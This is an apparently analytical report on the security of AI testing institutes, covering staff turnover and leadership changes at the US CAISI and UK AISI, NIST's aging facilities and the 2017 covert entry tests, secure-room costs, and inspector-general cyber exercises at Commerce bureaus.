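The US institute came close to losing most of its staff in February 2025. Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees who were still on probation, which typically lasts for the first year of a federal job. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the staff at the institute, which was little more than a year old, were on probation. Frazier put the number at risk across NIST at 497, about 15% of the agency's roughly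 3,400 employees.

Both articles appeared before any dismissals, so 497 is the size of the threat and says nothing about how many people lost their jobs. The institute itself survived, since Lutnick renamed it that June. NIST's budget figures give some indirect evidence about the staff:

| | 2025, actual | 2026, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in NIST's research account | 2,675 | 2,450 |
| Full-time equivalents in that account | 2,218 | 2,281 |
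| Posts in NIST's AI programme | 81 | 93 |
| Full-time equivalents in that programme | 67 | 82 |

A full-time equivalent is the work of one person employed full time for a year. NIST cut 225 research posts but planned for slightly more full-time equivalents, which suggests that many of the posts it cut were vacant. These figures don't show how many people left, because NIST could have lost experienced staff and hired others. The AI programme grew in both posts and full-time equivalents, but it includes work outside CAISI.

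The threat of dismissal may have hurt recruitment even where nobody was dismissed. Frazier warned that AI experts considering a government job might doubt how secure the job would be. An expert who gives up a large salary for public service can accept low pay more easily than the risk of losing the job in the first year.

CAISSI would face the same exposure if it grew quickly. Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff, and The Star counted roughly 100 people there. That puts CAISSI at around 30, or somewhat more if The Star left out some non-technical staff. The 34 posts in the 2027 request would roughly double its staff. For a year or so, about half its employees would be on probation and still learning the systems, and most of them would have been vetted at about the same time.

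The centre's leadership has been less stable than NIST's staff numbers. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, announced her departure in early February 2025, about two weeks before the reports of dismissals. NIST's director had already left, so neither body had a permanent head when staff were threatened with dismissal.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer wrote that this was partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official, Fall's appointment was interim from the start. If so, his exit is weaker evidence of trouble than its timing suggests, though it left the centre without a permanent director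 again.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISSI. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and was new to NIST, which announced his confirmation on 6 July (NIST, 2026), two weeks before he took on the second job. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks. In November, more than three months later, ABC News reported that the centre still had only an acting head, that other staff had left, and that officials were now reporting informally to the White House.

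The lack of a director affects security indirectly, because someone senior has to decide whether to move money from testing to better monitoring, or whether to turn down a company's documents because the centre can't store them safely. An acting head who also runs an agency of about 2,500 people has little time for such decisions and may prefer to leave them to a successor.

### Departures from the British institute

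UK AISI's leadership has changed too, though less abruptly. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and still held the post in mid-2026. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, left that full-time job at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She had helped establish the institute and build its technical research. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time position at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The institute therefore kept access to her knowledge, which it would have lost if she had joined a lab.

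In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings, including a call for people interested in becoming research director. None of the visible titles was for a job protecting the institute's own systems. Its security posts may have been full, or it may have been recruiting for them through the general call for its core technology team.

UK AISI changed departments at the same time. The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and its official page, *AI Security Institute*, now places it there. The Institute for Government, a think tank, expected the reorganisation to bring uncertainty and a loss of focus. It noted that the science department had early problems, some of them in recruiting senior staff, when it took over digital government. UK AISI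 may avoid these problems, but its managers had to deal with a new parent department while replacing a chief technology officer.

The Star's figure of roughly 100 covers all employees, while AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The difference matters for security because support staff may also have logins and building passes.

There is very little evidence on where staff go when they leave. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, now works for Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Moves to frontier labs would be unsurprising given the pay, but his move to a non-profit doesn't show how common they are.

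None of these accounts gives a turnover rate for either institute, and a few departures of well-known people aren't enough to calculate one. That would require the number of staff who left in a year and the average number employed. The 24-month terms don't determine the rate either. If all of a 100-person staff served exactly two years, 50 would leave each year, but some UK AISI staff may be permanent, and others may win permanent posts or extend their terms.

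### How departures weaken security

The most common risk is that a person's accounts stay open after they leave. A tester at CAISI might have logins from several AI companies, a NIST email address, a cloud account and access to shared code. NIST can close its own accounts, but each company controls the login it issued, so someone at CAISI has to remember to tell each company that the tester has left.

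Access keys are harder to deal with, because colleagues may share a key or copy it into several scripts. Closing the leaver's personal account doesn't disable those copies. The institute has to cancel the key, issue a new one and update every program that used it, which can interrupt a test. A busy team will be tempted to put this off.

If 20 people leave an institute in a year and each has ten accounts, an institute that closes 98% of those accounts on time still leaves four open past the deadline. A thief needs only one of them, and these accounts are good targets because their owners are no longer there to notice strange activity.

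Sudden dismissals make it harder to close the accounts of staff who leave. If the administration had dismissed most of the US institute's staff in February 2025, NIST would have had to close many accounts at once, with few people left who knew what they were. The dismissed staff would also have had a grievance. A departure at the end of a two-year term is much safer because the institute knows the date in advance.

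Staff who leave also take knowledge with them, which causes problems more slowly. UK AISI's quick response to its incident in July 2026 depended on staff who could tell strange traffic from a normal hacking test. People who had inherited the system a month earlier might have taken longer, particularly if its builders had left poor notes. Written instructions can explain how to stop a run, but they are less likely to record why an engineer allowed an unusual connection through the firewall years earlier.

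The institute's working style may not encourage careful notes. In August it advertised for a manager who could organise the cyber team "without imposing process that gets in the team's way". That is sensible for running research, but security depends on routine process that researchers find annoying, such as recording who has access to what and removing that access once it is no longer needed.

A vacancy in a security team can make all of this worse. A research group of eight that loses one member can usually drop a project, but a security team must still respond to alarms after the only person who understands them leaves. UK AISI's security chief has a 24-month approval, so the institute would do well to start looking for a successor at least six months before it ends, to leave time for interviews, vetting and a handover.

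Staff who leave still remember what they learned after their accounts are closed. A tester may learn how Anthropic arranges its safeguards and then take a job at OpenAI, or the reverse. Knowing how a rival's defences fit together stays useful for longer than knowing the details of a single flaw. None of the reports of these departures alleges that anyone took secrets to a competitor, but a lab worried about this could share less with the testers.

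### What recruits from the labs bring

Hiring from industry also creates conflicts of interest while staff are still at the institutes. Several senior staff at both institutes came from the companies whose models they test. Paul Christiano, CAISSI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

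A new hire's shares in an AI company are easier to measure than loyalty to a former employer. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive". It removed any financial reason to favour Anthropic or harm its rivals, but few engineers would accept such a loss for a two-year job. An institute could let them keep their shares and exclude them from tests of that company's models, but those tests would then lose the people who know the models best.

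Burns's removal shows that the centre may also lose a good recruit because the White House distrusts the lab where that person used to work. Transformer describes Burns as highly respected, and its account doesn't mention misconduct.

Recruits from industry probably improve security overall. Frontier labs are obvious targets for spies, so their former staff are likely to be used to hardware login keys, restricted code and alarms on large downloads. A ministry whose staff mostly write policy papers may have little experience of these measures. UK AISI also recruits from the intelligence agencies, where security habits are older and stricter. Without its special hiring route, the institute might have waited much longer for a security chief or ended up with a less skilled one.

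I find this mostly convincing for the security chief and the engineers who build the institute's systems, but less so for researchers in general. A researcher can be very good at breaking a model's safeguards and still be careless with a laptop. A lab has a large security team to catch such mistakes, but at a small institute the same researcher may be setting up the machines.

Exit rules can limit the harm when staff leave. An institute can require them to return every device, list the accounts they used and sign a reminder of their duty to keep secrets. It can also make them wait before joining a lab, but low pay makes this rule hard to impose. For someone who could earn $2 million a year, a six-month wait costs $1 million, about five times UK AISI's top annual pay for non-leaders. Many candidates would refuse the job on those terms. A rule that costs leavers less would let them return to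 a lab at once but keep them off work on competitors' weaknesses for a year, though the institute would have to trust the lab to enforce it.

Limiting what each tester can see works better, because it doesn't depend on what people do after they leave. A tester who has seen only one company's documents can take away only those. This is harder for a small institute. CAISSI has announced agreements with five companies and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Dividing the work by company and by risk gives 15 groups. With 30 people, each group has two members, so one resignation halves a group and two may leave nobody who understands its work. An institute of 100 could put six or seven people in each group. Smaller institutes probably have to let staff see more than they should, or accept that some tests will stop when someone leaves.

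### Staffing NIST's research reactor

NIST already has a team that must work around the clock, and has published figures on how hard that team is to staff. The NIST Center for Neutron Research runs a 20-megawatt reactor for scientific experiments, and in March 2026 it was preparing to restart the reactor after years of cleaning and repairs. *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (Vanek, 2026) includes an update from the centre's director, James Adams, who warned that the number of licensed operators had reached "critically low levels".

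The centre runs four shifts with at least three operators on each, or 12 in total. It aims for four per shift, or 16. It also wants to add a fifth shift, partly to give operators time to train, which would bring the total to 20. Adams expected to have "just enough" operators for round-the-clock work if trainees passed their licensing exams in the summer. Any departure would then affect that work.

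Four shifts are tight because each must cover 42 hours a week, even when nobody is on holiday or ill. With five shifts the average drops to about 34 hours, which allows time for leave and training. The earlier estimate for a security watch was 5.2 people per seat, or 15 to 16 for three seats. The reactor's minimum of 12 is well below that, while its goal of 16 nearly matches it.

Adams said government pay was the limit on both hiring and keeping operators, who can earn more elsewhere. The neutron centre is also much larger than CAISSI, with a planned 177 full-time equivalents in 2026. Its 12 operators would be about 7% of its staff. The ten people needed for a two-seat security watch would be about a third of CAISSI's staff, and they too could earn more in industry.

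The comparison has limits. Reactor operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for that particular reactor, so NIST can't hire a replacement who can start immediately. Network analysts are easier to find, and a contractor can supply them. But the reactor can shut down safely when it has too few operators, while a testing institute that loses its overnight monitoring staff will probably keep its network running because researchers need it the next day.

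## NIST's aging buildings and physical security

Most of NIST's building problems don't affect CAISI, the AI institute inside NIST, whose offices are in Washington and San Francisco. Construction of NIST's main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, which houses the agency's reactor, began in 1961. A second campus, in Boulder, Colorado, is ten years older. Many buildings on both campuses are in poor repair, and in 2017 federal auditors reported that their undercover agents had got into restricted areas of both.

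### The condition of the campuses

The fullest account of NIST's buildings is *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) by the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the US government on science. Congress had told NIST to commission an independent study, and a committee of outside experts toured both campuses, questioned staff and took repair figures from NIST's facilities office.

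The committee relied on a condition index, which is 100% minus the ratio of a building's repair costs to its replacement cost. A laboratory that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $12 million of repairs scores 88%. The Commerce Department's standard is 90% for buildings essential to NIST's work, including its laboratories, and 80% for most others. The laboratory in this example would fail, although people could probably still work in it.

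By this measure, 63% of NIST's research facilities and 69% of its other facilities fell short. The index covers only physical repair, so a low score is weak evidence of poor security. A high score is not evidence of good security, because a building with a sound roof could score 95% even if the staff at its door were careless.

*Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (Blatt, 2023) summarises the findings for the Academies on how poor facilities damaged research. Leaks and floods destroyed an electron microscope, and researchers at Boulder lost tens of thousands of hours to power cuts between August 2019 and April 2020. Technical staff lost 10% to 40% of their productivity to makeshift repairs and workarounds. The headquarters building in Gaithersburg flooded six times between 2021 and the committee's visit in March 2022. In the latest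 flood, a leak on the 11th floor reached all but three of the floors below.

The committee blamed the decline on more than 20 years of low funding and found no evidence that NIST's facilities office had caused it. NIST's advisory board had called the situation "alarming" in 2002. The National Academies recommended spending $420 million to $550 million a year for 12 years to reverse the decline. Of this, $300 million to $400 million would pay for major renovations and new buildings, and the rest for maintenance and smaller repairs.

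### Repair money and the backlog

Congress has provided far less than that. According to Vanek, NIST last received money for major renovations in 2018. The smaller fund for maintenance and repairs rose sharply in 2026, but the president's 2027 request would return it to the 2025 level:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and repair fund | $87.8 million | $128 million | $87.8 million |
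| Routine running costs | $53 million | $53 million | $53.8 million |
| Left for repair projects | $34 million | $75 million | $33.9 million |

NIST's construction account for 2026 was $386 million, but Congress directed two-thirds of it to outside projects. The National Academies had already criticised this practice. In 2022, $126 million of a $206 million account went to seven projects that did nothing for NIST's own buildings.

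In March 2026, Vanek put the maintenance backlog, the estimated cost of overdue repairs, at $678 million. If no further repairs came due, NIST would need about nine years to clear it at $75 million a year, or about twenty years at $34 million a year.

That assumption is far too optimistic. In 2022, NIST's facilities office estimated that routine upkeep alone required $115 million a year. If that estimate is right, the 2026 budget left only $13 million to reduce the overall backlog, and the 2027 request would let the backlog grow by about $27 million in a year, before counting any inflation since 2022. NIST might finish the repairs on its current list while other parts of its campuses got worse.

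NIST's slides describe the 2026 fund as "aligned" with the Academies' target of $120 million to $150 million for maintenance and small repairs. That description is generous, because the target is in 2022 prices and the committee wanted NIST to start at the top of the range, suspecting that the lower figure was far too small. The 2027 request is 27% below the bottom of the range.

The $678 million probably covers only the most urgent repairs, since Vanek calls it a "first wave" of essential projects. It is therefore not evidence that the backlog has shrunk from the $1.5 billion, in 2022 prices, that the National Academies reported. A third figure, $500 million, came up at a congressional hearing in 2021. Because these totals differ so much, any estimate of how many years it would take to clear the backlog is rough.

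Very little of the planned work concerns security. NIST lists six uses for its 2027 repair money:

- building controls in its most precise laboratories ($8.6 million)
- heating, ventilation and air conditioning ($7.7 million)
- emergency repairs ($5.5 million)
- lifts ($5.5 million)
- roofs and waterproofing ($4.0 million)
- fire safety, including new alarms at the reactor centre ($2.6 million)

None of these is for door locks, cameras, guards or secure rooms, though the routine operating budget or another budget could cover some of them. NIST's 12-year plan, which the Academies reviewed, did include $65 million for work on two campus gates, or 1.3% of the $5.1 billion total. The gates were not among the ten projects NIST ranked as priorities, which included a $50 million parking garage with a data centre in eighth place.

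The Academies criticised NIST for making its facilities office responsible for the agency's computer network, including the network's repair backlog, without giving the office money for it. The office then had to pay for network equipment from the same funds as boilers and roofs. This could matter more to an AI institute than a leaking roof. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing security fixes for old equipment, so delays in replacing it can leave known flaws open. The committee recommended reversing the transfer, and NIST may have done so since 2023.

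### The Boulder power failure

A failure in December 2025 shows how NIST's backup systems perform when a campus loses utility power. NIST uses atomic clocks at its Boulder campus to keep official US time, which it distributes over the internet and by other means. NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025), a message to users from Jeff Sherman, describes what happened when the power went out there.

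An automatic backup generator powered the clock laboratory for two days and then failed. For about two hours, the laboratory had no utility or generator power, but large battery banks kept all the clocks running, along with most of the equipment that measures and distributes the time. Staff on site started a reserve diesel generator, switched the laboratory over to it, and protected the temperature control for the most sensitive clocks. Utility power had returned by 21 December.

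The time signal probably drifted by no more than five microseconds (millionths of a second). NIST's time scale is normally about 5,000 times more accurate than that, but few users would have noticed. Time sent over the public internet is typically uncertain by about a millisecond, 200 times the drift, so Sherman left the Boulder internet servers running. Most users who need higher precision compare their clocks with NIST's through GPS satellites, and that service switched to clocks at NIST's site in Fort Collins, Colorado. The failure did affect some direct fibre-optic links.

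A generator that fails after two days is a weakness, but the batteries, the second generator and the staff on site prevented serious harm, and NIST had clocks elsewhere that didn't depend on Boulder. The national time signal justifies paying for that many layers of protection, which an ordinary office is unlikely to have.

A power failure can weaken security because electronic door readers, cameras and alarms all need electricity. Depending on its design, an electronic lock may stay locked or unlock when it loses power. Unlike a clock laboratory, a testing institute can stop work during an outage. Staff can end a test, shut down the machines and lock the doors with a key. They lose some work, but the outage gives a thief little advantage unless the alarms also fail and nobody is guarding the building.

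NIST has since planned better backup power and emergency communications at Boulder as part of its wildfire preparations, according to Vanek's slides from March 2026. The plan also lets NIST send staff home or close the campus on dangerous days. Any sensitive machines there would then depend on guards, locks and alarms.

### The covert tests of 2017

Two incidents led Congress to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to examine NIST's physical security. In July 2015 a federal police officer caused an explosion while trying to make methamphetamine in a partly vacant laboratory building on the Gaithersburg campus. He belonged to the force that protected the campus, so better locks on the outer doors would not have stopped him. In April 2016 someone with no connection to NIST got into a secured building at Boulder and then needed medical attention.

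GAO's *Physical Security* (2017) describes how agents tried to enter selected buildings on both NIST campuses during business hours, following prepared scenarios. They gained unauthorised access to various areas of each campus. GAO withheld its methods and detailed results as sensitive, but Federal Times reported that Representative Lamar Smith told a hearing in October 2017 that the agents had succeeded in 15 out of 15 attempts. Another congressman, describing a video of one test, said that an agent had evaded security staff with "very basic espionage techniques".

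GAO chose which buildings to test and warned that the results were only illustrative, so they don't prove that an intruder could have entered every building at NIST. But 15 successes in a row are hard to explain by luck. If NIST's defences had a one-in-five chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the agents would have had only a 3.5% chance of succeeding every time. NIST had already begun to tighten security after the explosion when the agents ran their tests.

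A 2017 GAO survey helps to explain the result. About three-quarters of NIST's scientific and technical staff thought that its leaders placed great importance on physical security, but a third had no experience of its annual security day. About 39% of associates, who include guest researchers, students and contractors, had never attended a security briefing or event, compared with 8% of federal employees. NIST had around 4,000 associates and 3,500 employees at the time. CAISI also takes guest researchers, so it would need to train them as carefully as its own staff.

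Staff in NIST's most sensitive buildings had to complete extra training or lose access, and they reported seeing significantly fewer colleagues break the rules than staff elsewhere did. Those buildings probably differed in other ways too, such as having fewer visitors. Even so, compulsory training is cheap, and a centre of 30 people could complete it in a day.

GAO also criticised how NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, divided security work. Commerce's Office of Security ran the campus police and the contract guards, while NIST ran the door alarms, cameras and access technology. The guards therefore used equipment that their managers didn't control. According to a Commerce official, the dispatch centre had no written procedures as a result, and its staff learned on the job. Some police officers told GAO that nobody asked for their views on technology they used every day.

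A law passed in January 2017 requires the Commerce Department to manage NIST's police and site security directly. It doesn't prevent the department from taking over the doors and cameras as well. GAO therefore recommended that Commerce and NIST compare the existing arrangement with a single office run by Commerce.

GAO has since marked all four of its recommendations as implemented. NIST adopted a plan for communicating with staff about security in January 2018. It revised its rules on assessing risk in March 2019, and Commerce updated its own that June. In January 2020, NIST and Commerce finished their comparison and decided to keep the split, saying that better communication since 2018 had reduced the risks. That conclusion calls for some caution because they were judging their own arrangement.

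GAO's record of these changes mentions no second round of covert tests. New policies and better communication should make entry harder, but only another round would show whether they have. The 15 successes are good evidence of how secure NIST's campuses were in 2016 and 2017, but after about ten years they are much weaker evidence of how secure the campuses are today.

### Where CAISSI works

Neither of CAISSI's offices is on the campuses GAO tested. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated in September 2026, describes the centre's work as in-person. Some staff may visit Gaithersburg regularly, since it is close to Washington and the centre reports directly to NIST's director.

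The centre also needs little from a building beyond desks, a good network and somewhere to run the models. Its cyber team tests models' hacking skills, and its chemistry and biology team mainly studies what models can do on a computer. The job descriptions give no indication that the centre needs the steady temperatures and vibration-free floors of a measurement laboratory.

NIST doesn't disclose where the centre's machines are. If most of the work runs in a commercial cloud, the cloud company supplies the guards, generators and cooling, and NIST's repair backlog hardly matters. Any machines in a server room at Gaithersburg depend on that campus's power, pipes and doors. Machines could also be in the centre's offices, where the landlord's arrangements would matter most.

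NIST's repair fund may do little for CAISI's offices in Washington and San Francisco. The fund's stated purpose is to build and maintain facilities that NIST uses in Gaithersburg, Boulder, Fort Collins and Kauai, Hawaii. A larger repair budget could therefore fix many of the faults that the National Academies found without improving physical security at either CAISI office.

The centre's rent is also hard to trace. The centre belongs to a budget programme that covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology. The 2027 budget for the whole programme includes $218,000 for rent to private and other landlords, and nothing for rent to the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides offices for much of the federal government. At an illustrative $60 per square foot, $218,000 would rent about 3,600 square feet, enough for 24 people at 150 square feet each. Another budget, or the Commerce Department,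 may well pay for some of the space.

The 2027 request would roughly double the centre's staff without adding money for rent, land or structures. The 34 new people might fit into existing offices, or NIST might find them room elsewhere. If they share desks and meeting rooms, it will be harder to keep one company's documents away from staff testing another company's model.

The federal system for setting building security, as GAO describes it, may also put small offices at a disadvantage. Officials give each building a security level from I to V, which determines its basic protection, by scoring five factors: how critical the work is, how symbolic the building is, how many people use it, how large it is, and how serious the threats to its occupants are. An office with 15 staff scores low on population and size, even if it has access to an unreleased model. Assessors can raise the level by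 one for unusual circumstances, and agencies can add protection after a risk assessment, but someone has to make the case for it.

In a building with several federal tenants, a committee of their representatives must approve security measures. CAISI might want stricter visitor checks than a neighbouring agency would accept or pay for. It could still lock its own rooms but might have little control over the lobby.

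Strangers are also easier to notice in a small office. In an office of 15 people, everyone knows who belongs there, while a confident stranger can pass for a contractor on a campus with thousands of employees and visitors. This familiarity costs nothing and would make some of the simplest ways of getting in harder, but it doesn't help at night, when the office is empty.

### Which building faults matter for security

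Most of the faults that the National Academies recorded are serious for scientists who measure mass or fabricate tiny devices, but have little to do with espionage or theft. Someone testing a chatbot by sending it prompts might never notice them.

| Fault | What happened at NIST | Importance for an AI testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Weak control of doors | GAO's agents succeeded in 15 out of 15 attempts | High: an intruder could reach laptops and unlocked screens |
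| Guards and door technology under separate managers | GAO found poor coordination in 2017 | Moderate: confusion can slow the response to an alarm |
| Unreliable power | A backup generator at Boulder failed after two days | Moderate: alarms, cameras and door readers can fail |
| Old network equipment | Its upkeep competed with other repairs for money | High if CAISSI's traffic passes through it |
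| Leaks and floods | Headquarters flooded six times in little more than a year | Low to moderate: mainly damage and lost work |
| Poor control of temperature, humidity and dust | Delays and errors in precision research | Low, except where servers need cooling |

Leaks are a slightly greater security risk than they first seem, because repair crews in empty offices can see papers and handle equipment, and an intruder could pose as a crew member. After the flood on the 11th floor, damaged offices needed extensive repairs while most staff were working from home. Another leak flooded the human resources department once or twice a year. An institute can reduce the risk by locking papers away and escorting repair crews.

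The lack of a secure room is a different kind of problem from a building defect or a lapse by guards. An office with sound plumbing, reliable power and alert guards can still be unsuitable for classified work.

### What a secure room requires and costs

CAISSI's staff may need such a room more often than they used to. The May 2026 agreements allow classified testing, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments". CAISSI employs only US citizens, which removes one obstacle to getting its staff cleared for this work.

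The US standard for a SCIF is Intelligence Community Directive 705. A government official reviews the plans before construction and accredits the finished room before anyone uses it. The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so that nobody can climb over them above the ceiling tiles, and they must keep conversations from being heard outside. The room needs an approved lock and an alarm, with guards or police close enough to respond quickly. Staff generally leave their phones and other personal devices outside. The room may also need electronic shielding if there is a risk that someone nearby could pick up signals from the equipment.

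These rules complicate AI testing because a tester in the room can't log in to a model over the internet. Either the room needs an approved connection to a classified network where the model is running, or someone has to bring in the model and the computers to run it. A large model may need far more power and cooling than an ordinary office can supply, in which case building faults that hardly matter elsewhere become expensive.

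The National Academies found that NIST expected major laboratory projects to cost $1,500 to $2,400 per square foot in 2022 prices, and judged this comparable to the cost of similar laboratories in industry. At those rates, a 1,000-square-foot secure room would cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.4 million, or 15% to 24% of CAISSI's annual budget.

This estimate is probably too high for a plain room with desks. NIST's estimates cover complex laboratories and can include demolition and site work, which an office conversion might not need. At half the rate, the room would cost $750,000 to $1.2 million. A room that had to hold a powerful computer cluster could easily cost more than the laboratory figure.

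Most of that is a one-time payment, whereas the two-seat network watch described earlier would cost $2.0 million to $3.6 million every year, so a basic secure room is much easier to afford. The room still has running costs, including alarm monitoring, inspections and someone to manage access. CAISI also has offices on opposite coasts. If its only secure room were in Washington, staff in San Francisco would have to fly across the country or find a nearby room that belongs to another agency. Building a second room would nearly double the cost.

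Secure rooms are also hard to move. If NIST gives up a lease, it loses the walls and wiring it paid for, and the next room needs its own accreditation. A centre with an uncertain budget and an acting director has good reason to hesitate before spending $1 million on a secure room in a rented office.

### UK AISI's premises

UK AISI works in London and discloses little about its building. It advertised a cyber post that requires SC clearance, so at least some staff presumably need a suitable place for secret material. They might use the institute's own secure room or one that several government teams share.

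The British institute has no scientific campuses like NIST's. It began in a policy department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, so it doesn't have to share a repair budget with a reactor or an atomic clock. Office departments also have leaking roofs and old wiring, but they are more likely to have experience protecting government papers than controlling humidity for an instrument.

The move to the Cabinet Office could still be disruptive. If the staff change buildings, they will need new passes, new network connections and possibly another accredited room. If they stay, the institute may belong to one department while another controls access to its building. NIST had trouble with a similar split when it managed its own locks but the Commerce Department managed the guards.

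## Security services run by the parent department

A testing institute that can't afford a full security operation can rely on inherited controls, which are security measures that its parent agency or department runs. If CAISI's staff use NIST email, for example, NIST blocks malicious messages for them, and the centre doesn't need its own mail security team.

Sharing a parent department's security services can save a lot of money. In fiscal 2024 the Commerce Department and its bureaus spent about $2.69 million on software that combines security data from 117,576 devices, or about $23 per device. A centre with 100 devices would account for roughly $2,300 of that.

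### Who runs what

Federal agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue. For each computer system, officials write a security plan that lists the measures and who is responsible for each. The system's owners may run a measure themselves, inherit it completely or share responsibility for it. With logins, for instance, the parent department might supply the technology while the institute decides who gets an account.

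The Commerce Department's central security operations centre guards the network's outer boundary, coordinates incident response and deals with other agencies. Many bureaus also have their own monitoring team, which handles daily security and is the first to check alarms. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management Hinder the Department’s Enterprise Cybersecurity* (2024), the department buys security tools for all its bureaus through a CISA programme, and each bureau runs them on its own machines.

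CAISSI's security plan is not public. The table applies the department's general arrangements to the centre, so some details may differ.

| Measure | Commerce Department | NIST | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | Guards the outer boundary and coordinates major incidents | Watches its own machines and investigates alarms | Explains which activity is a test and decides what to stop |
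| Security software | Buys many of the tools | Installs and runs them | Makes sure that no machine is left out |
| Fixing flaws | Sets deadlines and takes reports from outside researchers | Patches shared systems | Patches the test systems it builds |
| Logins | Sets the rules | Opens and closes NIST accounts | Decides who needs access and tells AI companies when a tester leaves |
| AI companies' material | Sets general rules for sensitive data | Provides some of the storage | Decides what to accept, where to keep it and who may open it |

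CAISI can't hand most of the work in the last column to NIST. NIST's security staff may know how to protect a file server, but they need someone at the centre to tell them which transcripts contain instructions for making a weapon and when an AI agent is supposed to be attacking a test machine.

Gaps are most likely where two organisations share a security measure or where each believes the other runs it. The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, found both problems by attacking the department's networks.

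### The simulated attack on another bureau

The most recent published test targeted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive American technology. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) gives the results of the evaluation, which ran from May 2024 to April 2025. BIS is a sister organisation of NIST, and the auditors did not test CAISI.

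The auditors assumed that an attacker was already inside, either an intruder or a disloyal employee. A few trusted people at BIS and the department knew about the test and helped coordinate it. The auditors worked remotely on three networks, imitating known hacking groups. They planted malicious software and hidden connections for the defenders to find, and tried to remove made-up personal and business records.

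The auditors took more than 100,000 of these records, including invented Social Security and passport numbers, from all three networks. On two of the networks, BIS first noticed the attack about nine days in, when the auditors deliberately did things they expected to set off alarms. It took BIS another four days to discover that records had been taken. On the third network, BIS did not notice the attack even when the auditors tried to get caught.

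None of the machines the auditors checked on that network had detection software. The security plan required it, but BIS staff had mistakenly recorded in 2022 that the department was providing it as an inherited control. The official list of shared controls excluded it, and anyone who compared the two documents could have found the mistake.

The other two networks had suitable software, but BIS waited for its alarms instead of using it to search for hidden intruders. The department's rules made such searches optional. The department's central team also monitored the networks, and the auditors recorded no earlier warning from that team.

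Once BIS did respond, it only partly cut off the auditors' access. It disabled an account the auditors were using but not the same user's administrator account. It blocked one of their internet addresses on only one of three networks. After the security team locked them out, the auditors telephoned the help desk, which gave them an administrator password without checking who they were. BIS's response plan listed goals but not the steps to reach them, so each staff member had to work out the steps.

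Good login technology didn't prevent basic mistakes either. BIS issued staff smart cards or security tokens but left their old passwords working. The auditors guessed the passwords of 847 of 6,638 accounts (13%), and 814 of the 847 still had the help desk's default password. Three employees had stored login details for a classified system on an unclassified network, although the accounts were inactive or the passwords had expired.

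An application for processing export licences couldn't limit staff to the cases they were working on, so an intruder with one account could read everything. That fault would be particularly serious at a testing institute. If CAISSI stored several AI companies' documents in such a system, one careless tester could expose all of them.

BIS accepted all 13 recommendations, so its defences may now be considerably better. The results are weak evidence about NIST, which has different staff and may configure its networks more carefully, but stronger evidence that an institute should check the controls it inherits. BIS made this mistake despite having its own monitoring team and a chief information security officer. A centre of about 30 people has fewer chances to notice a similar one.

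An earlier test found similar problems in the Office of the Secretary, which manages the department. In March 2022 the auditors carried out more than 70 hostile actions on the office's network, and its monitoring team missed over 98% of them, according to the inspector general's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program Increase the Risk* (2023). The central team found one by chance while updating its tools, and alerted the office two days after the test ended. Slow communication between the two teams then delayed the response. The teams tracked incidents in separate systems, and the auditors recommended sharing one system or giving each team access to the other's.

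Having two teams helped in that case because the central team caught something the local one had missed. An incident at CAISSI might also involve the centre's own staff and possibly the AI company whose model was being tested. Each party may notice something useful, but someone needs the authority to act before they have all shared their findings.

### Monitoring across the department

NIST also provides security services to the rest of the Commerce Department. It manages the computer system behind the department's shared monitoring programme, which is meant to show officials what machines each bureau has, what software those machines run and which flaws need fixing. The 2024 audit of that programme is the closest published evidence on NIST's own security work.

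NIST did well at tracking its equipment. Bureaus had to link every device to the official computer system it belonged to, so that defenders could tell whether a suspicious machine was, for example, a spare laptop or part of a critical system. By April 2024 NIST had linked devices to all 38 of its systems. The rest of the department had done so for only 31 of 265, or 12%.

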